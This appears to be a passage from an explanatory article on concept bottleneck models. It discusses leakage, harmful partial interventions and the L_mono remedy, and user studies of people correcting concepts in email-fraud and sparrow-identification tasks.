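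A reader can reproduce a strict model's prediction from its 22 concept scores, even when the prediction is wrong. Critics object that a reader can't do this with a leaky model, whose prediction also depends on 500 unnamed numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, a strict model's concepts don't fully explain its predictions either. But this confuses the model's prediction with the true species, which the 22 concepts don't determine. The two models differ by 25.7 points in accuracy, so they must give different answers on at least 25.7% of the photographs.

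He also compared the second stages by counting how many of the five largest weights for each species two models shared. The leaky and strict models shared 4.31 on average, while two strict models trained from different starting points shared 4.45. A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict one. This suggests that L_int makes the leaky model use the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model. However, as with the dense layer for film reviews, the five largest weights may not be the ones that determine the answer.

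Parisini and colleagues illustrate the risk with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the model's concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a clinician can't check the recommendation properly, and correcting the grade may change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

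A leaky model is a reasonable choice if users mainly want accurate answers and a way to supply what they know, but a poor one if they have to review the rule behind each decision. Another option is to add concepts. Koh and colleagues' independent bird model, which used 112 concepts and no unnamed values, identified 76.0% of the birds. That is slightly more than the leaky model with 22 concepts, although the experiments are not directly comparable.

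### Corrections that make the decision worse

L_int tests a model with every concept corrected, but a doctor will usually correct only one or two. Correcting some concepts and not others can do harm even without leakage. Suppose that a knee's grade is 0.5 times the narrowing score plus 0.3 times the bone spur score, and that the first stage overestimates one and underestimates the other:

| | Narrowing | Bone spur | Grade |
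|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Predicted values | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Only narrowing corrected | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The two errors happened to cancel out, so correcting one moves the grade away from the right answer. Leakage creates more dependencies of this kind, because an unnamed value may compensate for a mistake that the first stage often makes with a concept. If a person corrects the concept, the compensation remains and distorts the result.

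*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that his two conditions do not prevent such harm. In the paper's counterexamples, localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, yet replacing a predicted concept with its true value raises the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. The conditions describe where a model stores information, but they don't restrict how the second stage responds when only one part of its input changes.

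The team then measured the harm on bird photographs, with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any point was higher than with no corrections. With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average loss slightly, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful.

Their remedy is a further penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss:

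L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it).

During training, the penalty uses random sets of corrected concepts, because 50 concepts allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. It reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss along an order from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed close to 78%.

The harm was therefore common but small on average, and smaller still after the remedy. However, the effect on individual cases can be larger than the average. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a different intervention on birds, which raises the score of every concept labelled as present. Accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. The intervention corrected 60.67% of the original errors, or about 830 photographs, but it also changed 9.92% of the correct predictions, or about 440, to wrong ones. On ImageNet, the same method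 corrected 41.08% of the errors and changed only 2.67% of the correct predictions.

### What people do with the concepts

These experiments correct concepts using the dataset's labels, whereas a person has to notice an error before correcting it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested two bottleneck models with 705 online participants. Each model had six yes-or-no concepts and a logistic regression as its second stage, and the two stages were trained independently. This design leaves little room for leakage, so the results show how much concepts can help people under favourable conditions.

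In one study, participants judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". The model was right about eight of the ten emails, and participants received no feedback on their answers.

| Support | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| The model's prediction | 81% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% |
| Prediction and concepts that participants could change | 83% |

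All three kinds of support helped, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The concepts were useful mainly on emails that the model misclassified. Participants who saw the concepts were right on 68% of those emails, compared with 55% for those who saw only the prediction, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.047). On emails that the model classified correctly, both groups were right about 87% of the time, judging from the overall figures. Participants who could change the concepts did so mainly where the model had detected them wrongly.

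The other study asked people to tell two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts, and especially the ability to change them, can make people more accurate than the prediction alone. This happens only when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts, and actively use the controls. Badly detected concepts may also reduce people's trust in the model.

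People also change concepts to find out how a model works. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts used about half of their interventions to correct errors and the other half to try different values. Among lay participants with an accurate model, nearly 75% of interventions changed whether a concept was present. The experts intervened less as the study went on, which the paper interprets as a sign that they had learned how the model behaved.

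Leakage makes this kind of learning unreliable. In the opening example, someone who raises "red wing" from 0.91 to 1 sees the prediction change from A to B and may conclude that B has redder wings.
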